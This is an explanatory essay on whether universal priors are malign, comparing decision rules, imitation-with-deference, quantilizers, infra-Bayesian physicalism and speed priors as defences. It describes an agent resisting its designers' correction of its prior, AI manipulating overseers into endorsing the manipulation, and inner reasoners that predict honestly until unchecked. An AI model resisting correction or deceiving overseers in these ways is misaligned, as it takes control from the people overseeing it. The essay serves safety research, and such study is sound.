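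None of this proves that a good filter is impossible. Cryptographers have designed protocols that resist every attack in a vast class because they could define that class precisely. Simulation hypotheses have no such definition yet, and one participant in the 2016 discussion concedes that every credible proposal for recovering a utility function still relies on something like the universal prior.

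### Small weights and large stakes

Weighing the stakes protects the people in Matolcsi's story, but it ruined the hospital agent. In the simplified hospital example, that agent would have carried on as usual if it had acted on the most probable hypothesis.

| | Weight of the malign hypothesis | Stakes if it is false | Stakes if it is true | Acting on the most probable hypothesis | Acting on expected value |
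|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, with a million simulations | 0.999999 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | Complies | Refuses |
| Hospital | 0.000001 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | Refuses | Complies |

Weighing hypotheses by expected value therefore reduces the influence of probable hypotheses with little at stake and increases that of improbable ones with a great deal at stake. Simulators who know how an agent decides might adapt by running many copies that each need little compute to influence an Oracle that reports probabilities, and by promising a few copies enormous rewards to influence an agent that maximises expected value.

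Whether the agent is better off depends on which of these is harder for the simulators. Giving honest rewards uses up their resources, which favours weighing hypotheses by expected value. But a program needs only a few extra bits to describe a vastly larger world, so the stakes a hypothesis describes can grow much faster than its weight falls. A tight bound on utility would limit those stakes, but also how much the real border could matter in the treaty case.

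## Decision rules that do not trust a single model

In both cases, a single hypothesis decided the choice, because of its stakes at the hospital and its weight in the treaty dispute. An agent might prevent this by keeping all its hypotheses but combining them in some way other than a weighted sum. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, mostly for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory, and both have led to rules that could matter here. Each rule works only if the malign hypothesis can't influence some other part of the procedure, such as a list of hypotheses or a human adviser, so it matters what that part is and whether the agent or its designers supply it.

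### Choosing by the worst case

In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would pay less for a bet on the second urn than for the same bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if the chance of red is below one half, the chance of black must be above it.

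A set of probabilities does explain it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes an agent that gives red an interval of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that interval. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays $100 for drawing red from the second urn is worth $40, and so is the same bet on black. Either bet on the first urn is worth $50.

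This is an example of maxmin expected utility, a rule that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. If C is the agent's set of probability distributions, the value of an action a is

V(a) = the lowest expected utility of a under any distribution in C

and the agent takes the action with the highest V. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. As in Savage's theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it had a particular utility function and a particular set C. One axiom is uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The theorem doesn't specify which set an agent ought to have.

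Kosoy points out that the rule is mathematically the same as a game against an opponent who picks the worst distribution, although that opponent only represents caution about risks that nobody can quantify. The hospital example shows why this similarity shouldn't attract an agent that fears a real opponent.

| | Pay the wages | Call in the auditors | Send the reserve away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hypothesis | 10 | 5 | −100 |
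| Malign hypothesis | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Worst case | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100 |

The agent sends the reserve away. With these stakes, an agent that maximised expected utility would do so only if the malign hypothesis had a weight of at least about 10 percent. Under the worst-case rule, the weight makes no difference, and any predicted loss above 100 would be enough to make the agent send the money away. Randomising sometimes helps under this rule, and here it helps a little. The agent's best mixture is to pay the wages about 9 percent of the time and give the money away otherwise, for a worst case of about −90.

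A merely pessimistic hypothesis that predicts a loss of 1,000 whatever the agent does is harmless if the agent maximizes expected utility. Under a worst-case rule, it gives every action the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

The agent's choice therefore depends on which distributions are in the set. Designers could admit only mixtures that give the malign hypothesis at most 5 percent of the weight. Paying the wages would then have a worst case of −40.5, against −100 for sending the reserve away, so the agent would pay. With a limit of 11 percent, it would send the reserve away. The limit therefore has to be roughly as low as the weight at which the hypothesis would determine the choice of an agent that maximised expected utility. Someone also has to know which hypotheses to limit, and an agent that can't recognise a malign hypothesis can't do this itself.

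### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism that uses the worst case more sparingly. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions that describes some features of the world and leaves others open. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. This hypothesis makes no predictions about the other bits, so the agent assumes the worst about them. The agent also has a prior over hypotheses of this kind. If hypothesis i is the set Kᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy π is

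V(π) = w₁ × (lowest expected utility of π in K₁) + w₂ × (lowest expected utility of π in K₂) + …

The theory is meant for agents whose world is too complicated to be one of their hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent is certain that the world is simple enough for it to model completely, which Kosoy calls a dogmatic belief. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn that the world has some simple property without assuming anything about the rest. This might remove one advantage that simulators have over an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent may have no honest hypothesis that predicts everything as well as clever simulators could, but a partial hypothesis only has to be right about the features it covers.

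One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms follow known formulas with a few unknown numbers, and nobody understands the third. Kosoy's algorithm learns the unknown numbers while assuming the worst about the third symptom. Its performance is compared with the best result that a doctor who knew the numbers could guarantee. Over N months, its total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of N, so the average shortfall per month shrinks towards zero. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies a similar problem, notes that this guaranteed result is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. But the doctor gets feedback every month and can correct a bad prescription, whereas a malign hypothesis can stay harmless until a decision that nobody can reverse.

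The formula also reintroduces weights on the hypotheses. A malign hypothesis can be a set containing a single distribution, and it then affects the choice exactly as it would under expected utility. Infra-Bayesian choice alone therefore doesn't protect the hospital from such a hypothesis.

If an infra-Bayesian agent updated every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule alone, it might abandon a plan it had good reason to make. The theory therefore gives each distribution a number that tracks the utility at stake in cases the agent's observations have ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls this number an offset. Kosoy regards the resulting theory as a formal version of updateless decision theory. If that is right, Wyeth's worry about agents that make sacrifices for worlds they know they aren't in may also apply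 to infra-Bayesian agents.

The agent has to trust its prior over sets, and designers would have to supply that prior. In the discussion under Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Kosoy says that specifying the right prior would get designers most of the way to building a general AI, and that a solution is far off. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension, is an attempt to improve the prior.

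### Limiting extreme claims

Other rules limit how much an extreme prediction can affect a decision. The usual test for them is Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger demands a small sum and threatens to use magical powers to cause an enormous loss if the agent refuses. Suppose paying costs the agent 10, the threatened loss is a quadrillion, and the agent thinks the threat has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real. Refusing then has an expected loss of 1,000, so the agent pays. If the agent decides the chance is a trillion times smaller, the stranger can name a loss a trillion times larger. The Solomonoff prior doesn't prevent this, since its weights can fall much more slowly than the stakes grow.

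Most people think the agent should refuse. The arithmetic is the same in the original hospital case, but the threat comes from a forecast rather than from a stranger the agent could disbelieve.

One remedy is to bound the agent's utility. If no loss can exceed 1,000 units of utility, a malign hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can change the expected utility of paying the wages by only about 0.001, so the agent pays them. Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for decision theory, already imply such a bound when they cover acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

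The drawback is that the agent ignores differences in loss beyond the bound. If losses count in full up to 1,000 and no further, it prefers a 50% chance of losing a million to a certain loss of 600. An agent whose values really are bounded would see nothing wrong with this choice, but people who want the agent to prevent very large disasters would object to it.

The bound also protects large decisions better than small ones. To make the agent give up something worth c, a hypothesis that predicts the maximum loss L if the agent refuses needs a weight of roughly c/L. With a bound of 1,000, it needs a weight of about 10 percent to get the reserve but only about one in 10,000 to get a favour worth 0.1. Simulators could therefore ask for many small favours. Lowering the bound would make this harder, but the agent would then care less about real disasters.

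The agent could instead ignore any possibility with a probability below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. This also prevents the mugger and the original hospital forecast from influencing its decisions. Ignoring a hypothesis is less drastic than deleting it, because the agent can keep updating the hypothesis's probability and take it seriously if evidence raises that probability above the threshold.

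But real dangers can be improbable too. If the hospital's oxygen store has a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire on any given day, an agent that considers each day separately will never pay for an inspection, even though the chance of a fire over thirty years is about 1 percent. It would pay if it considered all thirty years together, so its choice depends on how it groups the possibilities. Similarly, the agent will ignore a 1 percent chance of ruin if it divides that chance into 10,000 scenarios with a probability of one in a million each. If the possibilities are divided finely enough, even the true hypothesis could fall below the threshold. Designers therefore have to choose a way of grouping possibilities as well as a threshold, and a bad choice could make the agent reckless.

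Neither remedy helps against a malign hypothesis that has substantial weight and predicts moderate losses. If the malign hypothesis in the table has a weight of 30 percent, paying the wages has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −293, and sending the reserve away has an expected utility of −70. The predicted loss is within the bound and the probability is far above the threshold, so the agent sends the reserve away. Christiano's argument concerns hypotheses that might have even more weight, and they would not need to predict an enormous loss to influence the agent.

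### Acting only on agreement

An agent could also act by itself only when its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask someone it trusts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this idea to an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of what the demonstrator would do. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
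2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives to the demonstrator taking that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act and updates the weights on the result.

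In a hospital version, the demonstrator is an experienced manager. Four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and the heaviest is malign. With α at 0.1, the agent keeps the first two but drops the third, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the combined weight of the first three.

| | Pay the wages | Delay them | Send the reserve away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malign model, weight 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
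| Honest model, weight 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The agent acting alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays the wages itself with probability 0.2 and otherwise asks the manager. It never sends the reserve away on its own, even though its leading model predicts that the manager probably would.

This method takes a minimum, as maxmin expected utility does, but with nearly the opposite effect. Maxmin judges each action by the lowest payoff any model predicts for it, so one malign hypothesis can rule out every action except the one its simulators want. Here the minimum is over the probabilities the models assign to the demonstrator taking an action, so one accurate model is enough to rule out anything the demonstrator would never do. The agent only has to detect that the models' predictions differ, not work out which model is malign.

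The method's guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. The true model stays among those the agent keeps, at every step, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1/100 and α is 1/10,000, that is 99 percent. The agent also asks for help less and less often. If the agent has A actions to choose from, and one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

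A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this total is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero, although the agent may never stop asking completely.

The main theorem concerns events, such as disasters, that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. It gives an upper limit on the probability that such an event happens under the imitator while the true model remains among those the imitator keeps. The limit falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. The theorem assumes that the same action has the same effects whoever takes it.

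The limit is extremely loose. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the total for asking can be as high as about 5 × 10¹⁵, so the agent could ask at every step for longer than anyone could use it. For a single decision, the limit on disasters falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability below about one in 10⁷³⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore shows that protection is possible in principle but does not guarantee any in practice.

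A small simulation went much better. The imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the person who normally made these choices. Clients would leave if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. No client left in any of the 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the recommendations.

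Cohen and colleagues see two requirements as the method's main weaknesses. The agent's hypotheses must include the true model, which they admit is often unrealistic, and the designers must set α a few orders of magnitude below w without knowing w. The designers also need an available demonstrator who acts well. As with default actions, asking is safe only if waiting does little harm. The designers supply all of this, so the method doesn't rely on the agent to judge its own beliefs.

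Kalai's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a related method that compares the probabilities several AI models give to the same output. It is meant to catch harms that nobody could detect by examining the output. Disagreement can reveal a bad model only if some of the others are sound, so here too somebody has to choose the models well.

### How much malign weight the method can tolerate

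If malign models outweigh the true one by a million to one, as in the earlier table of description lengths, α must be below about one in a million for the agent to keep the true model. But the limit on how much the agent asks grows with the cube of 1/α, and with an α that small the agent considers so many models that they will often disagree.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gives an example with N models, only one of which is true, and N important decisions. At one decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true model disagrees. At each of the others, a different bad model disagrees with the right action while all the rest recommend it. The agent sees one model disagreeing with all the others every time and can't tell whether it is the true one, so it has to ask about every decision. If all the models start with equal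 weight w, it asks roughly 1/w times, which could be far too many.

Cohen accepts the reasoning but thinks the case is unrealistic because most wrong models would make an ordinary mistake early on. Each time an observation eliminates half of them, the true model's share of the weight doubles. The later outcome depends on the ratio of malign weight to true weight. Cohen also expects malign models to choose the same few valuable moments to mislead the agent, so one question would expose many of them. Christiano replies that a competent malign model would avoid those moments because the agent would probably ask for help.

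Kosoy's simpler algorithm shows where the ratio comes from. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, that malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, and that every prediction is either 0 or 1. The agent discards any hypothesis with a weight below δ, then adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each prediction. It follows the prediction with more weight if the lead is greater than ε, because malign hypotheses can't have produced a lead that large. It also follows a prediction that all the survivors share. Otherwise it asks the user.

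While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The number of questions is therefore roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, the agent needs about a hundred questions. Christiano agrees that this settles the number of questions when the user always gives the same answer in the same situation, but he thinks there is a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The agent might then need about 10³⁰ questions, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion questions per second.

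Christiano's reason is that the hypotheses may be enormous. If each takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if the true one needed 100 bits more than a malign one. Cohen guesses that the true one is shorter, because a malign hypothesis has to work out the right answer and also decide when to give a wrong one. Christiano replies that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program may search for a much longer program and then run it.

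Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, compare two explanations of an agent's data. In one, intelligent beings pick an important world that they can exploit and broadcast observations from it. In the other, the data come from an important, exploitable world without any such beings involved. They think the second is much simpler because it leaves out the beings. Both explanations must also specify which world the observations come from and where in it, so including the beings doesn't shorten that part. This difference in simplicity would make ε/δ small only if "important and exploitable" has a short direct definition. Christiano's simulators would work out for themselves what is important, so their program doesn't need to include the definition.

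Kosoy first expected the ratio to be small unless the agent was in a simulation, but later accepted that a simulation hypothesis could have a much shorter bridge rule, and suggested changing the prior. Until someone can bound the ratio, designers can't know how cautious to make the agent. Christiano also suggests that many such systems might stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting would be most harmful to the people they rely on.

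### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how far an agent's beliefs can change its behaviour. It starts from a base distribution, a range of actions with probabilities that the designers consider reasonably safe, such as a record of what competent managers do. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. If the base distribution gives action a a probability of γ(a), then

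probability of taking a ≤ γ(a) / q

whatever the agent believes. If managers send the whole reserve to a stranger once in a million decisions and q is one tenth, the agent does so at most once in 100,000. This holds even if a malign hypothesis has all the weight, which neither a bound on utility nor a probability threshold could achieve. Any expected harm is likewise at most ten times what the base distribution would cause.

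In return, the agent gives up some of the benefit of good forecasts. It chooses at random from the best tenth of ordinary actions even when it knows which is best, and it will rarely find a solution that managers hardly ever try. A smaller q improves its choices but weakens the limit, and as q approaches zero the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser.

Simulators can also cause harm through common actions. Suppose that each month managers have a one-in-ten chance of paying a tenth of the original reserve to a new supplier. With q at one tenth, a malign hypothesis that ranks this payment first can make the agent choose it every month. The reserve is then gone after ten months, although managers who decided independently each month would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making all ten payments. Choosing among complete ten-month plans instead would limit the agent's chance of this sequence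 to one in a billion, but designers would need a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

Designers can't leave that distribution to the agent. They can compile one from records of past decisions, but the records won't cover every new situation. If the agent fills the gaps by predicting what a competent manager would do, it uses its world model, and a malign hypothesis in that model could make sending away the reserve look like normal practice.

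## Correction from outside the agent

Many of the safeguards above rely on something designers supply, such as a limit on a weight, a demonstrator or a record of what competent managers do. Designers could also correct the agent's prior. They avoid the regress the agent faces because they don't have to use its beliefs to judge those same beliefs.

### The designer's standpoint

Suppose the designers inspect the agent in the simplified hospital example and find that it gives the malign hypothesis a weight of one in a million, while their own estimate is one in ten billion. They can conclude that the agent's prior gives the hypothesis 10,000 times too much weight. Their reasoning doesn't depend on the hypothesis's forecast of ruin.

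But the designers' estimate comes from a world model too, and they face the same difficulty as the agent in showing that nobody planted their beliefs. Consulting them helps only if their world model is better than the agent's.

People outside the agent might be able to correct it, for two reasons. Simulators concentrate on whoever makes the important decision, so the people around that decision maker have less reason to suspect a simulation, like the farmer in Matolcsi's story. People also don't reason with the universal prior, so a flaw in that prior need not affect them. Neither reason is conclusive. Simulators could simulate the whole Earth, and designers choosing a prior for a powerful agent are making an important decision themselves.

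Simulators may also predict what the designers will choose. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that designers will pick a universal computer that looks simple to them, which depends on what their universe's physical laws make easy to build. Inhabitants of a simpler universe might be able to work this out. One remedy, which Xu considers in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, is to let very precise historical data determine the choice of computer. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history to find out which version of the prior they were facing, and could no longer concentrate on the versions that favour them. This assumes that the history is hard to simulate in every universe, and that simulators who favour different versions can't coordinate.

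### Priors for agents inside the world

Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be computed by anything, and in the earlier table of description lengths this cost the ordinary hypothesis 90 bits. A prior for embedded agents would remove that cost. Kosoy sketched one in a discussion with Christiano:

1. Draw a description of the physical world from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number m from a distribution with a very high average.
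3. Draw a random machine with m internal states, which reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which state it is in.
4. Feed the output of the first step through this machine. The result is what the agent observes.

The machine serves as the bridge rule. Kosoy expects the laws of physics to be short but possibly slow to compute, and bridge rules to be easy to compute but possibly long. Since this prior allows every hypothesis a long bridge rule, simulators gain little by offering a shorter one.

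Christiano had considered a similar idea but ran into trouble with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. Such a universe has a short description, and a hypothesis could use its bridge allowance to pick out whichever computation fits the data. Kosoy replies that the allowance permits less than it seems to. To pick out a program of k bits, the machine must contain a particular arrangement of about k states, and the chance that a random machine contains it is roughly m^(−k). If m is 1,000 and k is 20, that chance is one in 10⁶⁰. Describing the same program directly takes only 20 bits, which corresponds to a chance of about one in a million.

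*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose hypotheses cover whole universes, including the agents themselves, whereas AIXI's hypotheses cover only the agent's environment. These agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the true universe is among their hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth even when other agents are modelling them in turn. This addresses Wentworth's concern about worlds that contain the predictor.

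This work does less to address malign hypotheses. Each hypothesis still has to specify one particular stream of actions and observations, and a predictor that converges in the long run can still make a false prediction at the one decision that matters. The work uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to let agents model one another. Christiano suspects that a predictor built on such an oracle would have the same problem as Solomonoff induction.

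### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* changes what a hypothesis describes. As Kosoy explains to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, hypotheses usually describe what the agent will see, so some absurd exceptions add little complexity. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI could adopt the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. This exception adds only a few bits to the hypothesis, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of an observation. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since nothing in physics singles out that camera.

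A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. It describes the world from no one's point of view, so the agent has to find itself in that world. The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that this program would respond to a red room by raising its left hand, and then that it would respond by raising its right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, then something in that world runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. Otherwise, it doesn't. This operation, which Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform, replaces a bridge rule.

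As a result, the number of copies no longer matters. Wei Dai's trillion simulations count for no more than one, because a world either runs the program on a given input or it doesn't. Kosoy defends this by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do in the same room. It is much less clear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors counts as two.

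The comparison of description lengths also changes. In the earlier table, the ordinary hypothesis needed 300 bits and the malign one 280. Most of those bits covered reading out an answer and locating the decision maker, which a physicalist agent does for itself. The ordinary hypothesis then needs only 60 bits, for the laws of the agent's world. The malign one needs those 60 bits plus 40 for the simulators' laws. On these invented figures, the ordinary hypothesis goes from 20 bits behind to 40 bits ahead, and a 40-bit lead is a factor of about a trillion in prior probability.

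Kosoy also hopes to prove a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says roughly that people who start with the same prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing. An AI and its user don't share a prior if each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. So the AI can conclude it is in a simulation while the user, with the same evidence, should not. Physicalist agents in the same universe might not be able to disagree this way, but Kosoy has not yet stated the theorem precisely.

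Kosoy told Filan that some agents could discover physicalism as one of their hypotheses, so designers might not need to build it in. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code and AIXI's is infinitely long. An agent with access to a computer that can run a short version of its own program might discover it, though Kosoy thinks starting out as a physicalist would still have advantages.

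The theory has a problem that is unrelated to simulators. Its agents can never prefer that the world run fewer computations, so they can't object to a computation merely because it amounts to someone suffering. Kosoy considers this apparent conflict with human values the strongest objection to the theory.

### Whether embeddedness is enough

Christiano accepts that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses, but doubts that this solves the problem, because simulators still choose which worlds to simulate. If they concentrate on worlds where somebody is about to make an important decision using an exploitable prior, their hypothesis may need fewer than 60 bits to specify the laws of the agent's world. In the example, it matches the ordinary hypothesis if this selection saves 40 bits. Xu roughly estimated the advantage of being selective at 30 to 40 bits, so the ordinary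 hypothesis might keep very little of its lead.

Kosoy asks what the malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't. Selection by simulators saves bits only if they especially favour worlds with laws like the agent's. If they do, Kosoy thinks an agent that takes simulators seriously is responding to real evidence. Kosoy claims that physicalism removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, but not that it eliminates them. This would allow methods that tolerate a moderate advantage, such as asking for help when hypotheses disagree. Christiano doesn't think embeddedness alone would reduce the advantage that far.

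Christiano would rather have the agent judge policies by their effects on what it values, and doesn't see what physicalism adds to this. Kosoy answers that physicalism is a precise form of this idea. A physicalist agent evaluates whole policies and has no separate expectations about what it will experience next. Their remedies are therefore more similar than they first appear, and they now disagree mostly about how accurate the prior must be.

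Christiano fears that designers who overlook a single consideration will leave a gap for simulators to exploit. They might choose a poor programming language or fail to account for what intelligent beings learn about mathematics while they evolve. Kosoy thinks most such gaps are harmless. If a prior wrongly favours one type of world, it also favours simulators who evolved in that type of world. Those simulators will tend to share the bias and aim at worlds like their own, so they will be worse at predicting other types of world. This argument is plausible for simulators who share the designers' blind spots, but weaker for simulators who have studied how other civilisations choose their priors.

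### Priors that penalise running time

Programs that simulate civilisations get their weight from being short, but they are extremely slow, so designers could penalise slowness. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program of L bits that runs for T steps has a weight of about 2^(−L)/T. The figures below, also invented, show how this might affect the two hypotheses and a program that predicts the data quickly without simulating any world.

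| | Length in bits | Logarithm of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hypothesis | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Malign hypothesis | 280 | 130 | 410 |
| Fast predictor | 330 | 40 | 370 |

The penalty puts the malign hypothesis 10 bits behind the ordinary one, but the fast predictor beats both. A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* expects a similar result, because simulating the real universe takes so much computation that a limit on running time would usually exclude it as a hypothesis. The search would then select whatever program predicts well within the limit, which might be a more efficient learning algorithm with its own prior. Another participant replies that a general learning algorithm running some program is almost never the shortest way to run that program. The first participant answers that a moderately complex world can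 easily take more bits to describe than many learning algorithms.

If the fast predictor is a learning algorithm, it may have goals. Xu reports AI researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that penalizing running time doesn't rule this out. For example, a quick way to classify images is to search for a neural network that classifies them and then use it. Searching for a fast network might take longer than searching for a slow one, so the program with the shortest total running time might end up with a slow network. That network could use its spare steps to pursue some other aim.

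A malign hypothesis also doesn't have to simulate a civilisation. Kosoy argues that a capable reasoner could estimate what simulators tend to want in the way economists estimate prices, without working out any particular universe in detail. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* questions this kind of argument, asking whether an abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens. The reasoner probably would if the aliens' influence depended on an exact message, but a rough estimate might be enough for wishes that nearly all simulators share.

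A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests a much harsher penalty, with weights proportional to 2^(−T), so that each extra step of computation halves a hypothesis's weight, just as an extra bit of length does. This would eliminate hypotheses that simulate civilisations, but also almost every other hypothesis that involves a long calculation, including most of science.

### Matching the reasoners inside the prior

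Christiano traces malign hypotheses to a general weakness of universal priors. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c × Q(x) for every sequence of observations x. A universal prior therefore never does much worse than Q in the long run. But c may be tiny, so how Q gets its weight matters until the agent has a lot of data. A true belief can appear directly, as a program that describes the world, or indirectly, through a program that contains a reasoner with a better prior.

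Suppose that describing the world directly takes 300 bits. Describing a reasoner takes 100 bits, and specifying the same world under the reasoner's own prior takes another 150. The indirect description takes 250 bits in total, so it has about 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the direct one.

The reasoner can arrive at a better prior by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its actions make a difference, which excludes most programs. But Christiano expects the simplest reasoners of this kind to have goals, so they may stop predicting honestly once nobody can check them.

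Christiano once looked for ways to live with a bad prior but came to favour giving the agent a good one, so that no reasoner inside its hypotheses could do better. If the agent in the example could also pick out the true world with 150 bits, the indirect route would still need 250, which is 100 more. The agent's prior can be imperfect as long as it is at least as good as any that its hypotheses contain. In a later exchange with Kosoy, Christiano adds that designers wouldn't have to anticipate every improvement. If a reasoner inside a hypothesis could notice that certain decisions are especially worth simulating, the agent should notice this too, and care correspondingly more about getting those decisions right.

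Christiano judges a prior by comparing it with the one people would endorse on reflection, so the standard again depends on the designers' uncertain views. When asked about the simulation argument, Christiano said that most people like us are in simulations by a simple count, but that the answer is unclear under a more realistic weighting. Designers this unsure can still object to a prior that makes an agent certain, for a bad reason, that it is simulated, though they can't say with confidence what probability the agent should assign instead.

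### Whether the agent would accept a new prior

Suppose the designers offer the hospital agent a new prior that gives the malign hypothesis a weight of one in ten billion. The agent would comply with the stranger under its current prior but carry on as usual under the new one.

| | Keep the old prior and comply | Accept the new prior and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility by the agent's estimate | 0 | about −9,990 |
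| Expected utility by the designers' estimate | 0 | about 9 |

The agent therefore sees the correction as a serious loss, as one would expect from immodesty. Designers can avoid the disagreement by changing the prior before the agent can resist. Once it can resist, they need it to defer.

The agent might defer to its designers because it regards them as better informed. It would then treat their estimate as evidence. For example, it might accept their figure of one in ten billion if they are well informed and keep its own figure of one in a million if they aren't. Its new weight for the malign hypothesis is the average of the two figures, weighted by how confident it is that the designers are well informed. To carry on, it needs a weight below about one in a billion, so it must be more than 99.9 percent sure that they are well informed, which is a level of trust few people have in their doctor.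 Under the malign hypothesis, moreover, the designers may be simulated people who know nothing about the simulators.

Designers might also make the agent value accepting their changes, regardless of the consequences it expects. If they set this value at 20,000, it outweighs the loss of 9,990 in the table, but a loss ten times as large, predicted by a malign hypothesis, would outweigh it. If accepting changes had absolute priority, no predicted loss could outweigh it. But the agent would then accept any change, even one from an impostor, unless it could recognise its real designers, which it would have to do using its world model.

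### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of mind

Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) asks when an agent should let someone else change its mind. It begins with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that, on learning his probability, she would adopt it as her own:

P(claim is true, by Alice's lights, given that Bob's probability is p) = p

Endorsement can cover some topics and not others. For example, Demski wouldn't defer to the person he'll be in a year about what he had for lunch yesterday.

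If an AI completely endorsed its own future opinions, including those it would have after people retrained it, it would act on any it could foresee. For example, if it foresaw on Tuesday that people would decide on Wednesday that it should already have shut down, it would shut down on Tuesday. It would also adopt a replacement prior as soon as it could foresee one. But it would have no reason to care how its opinions changed, so it might manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, or take control of the feedback and tell itself that doing so had been right.

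Demski wants the AI to trust its future beliefs only to the extent that it expects to reach them legitimately. Legitimacy is the standard that good reasoning meets, and endorsement is someone's estimate of whether reasoning meets it. When such an AI considers manipulating its overseers, it gives no weight to the conclusions it would reach afterwards. Demski warns against building an AI that seeks whatever people would most strongly endorse, because it would probably find flaws in their judgment.

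Demski lists dozens of possible marks of legitimate reasoning and suspects that no simple theory covers them all. He notes that Solomonoff induction captures some of them but leaves open the choice of universal computer, which the malign prior arguments show to be important. AIs would therefore have to keep learning about legitimacy from people. This would be safe only if an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy used it to get a better one, and Demski just sketches the argument that it would.

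The marks can be tried out on a malign hypothesis that makes a good case for sending away the hospital's reserve.

| Mark of legitimate reasoning | Does the case for sending the reserve have it? |
|---|---|
| The argument is logically valid | Yes |
| Its assumptions are simple | Yes, by the universal prior's measure |
| The same method has worked in many other cases | Yes, until the important decision |
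| Nobody designed it to reach a particular conclusion | No, but the agent can't see this |
| Its prior is close to one that people endorse | No |
| Independent lines of reasoning agree | No |
| Other people have had a chance to object | Only if the agent asks them |

The case does well on the criteria that concern the argument itself, but badly on those that concern where it came from or how other people regard it. An agent that gave enough weight to its origin and to other people's views would hesitate before making the transfer, unlike the standard agent. But it would also hesitate over a true and urgent warning that nobody else had yet understood.

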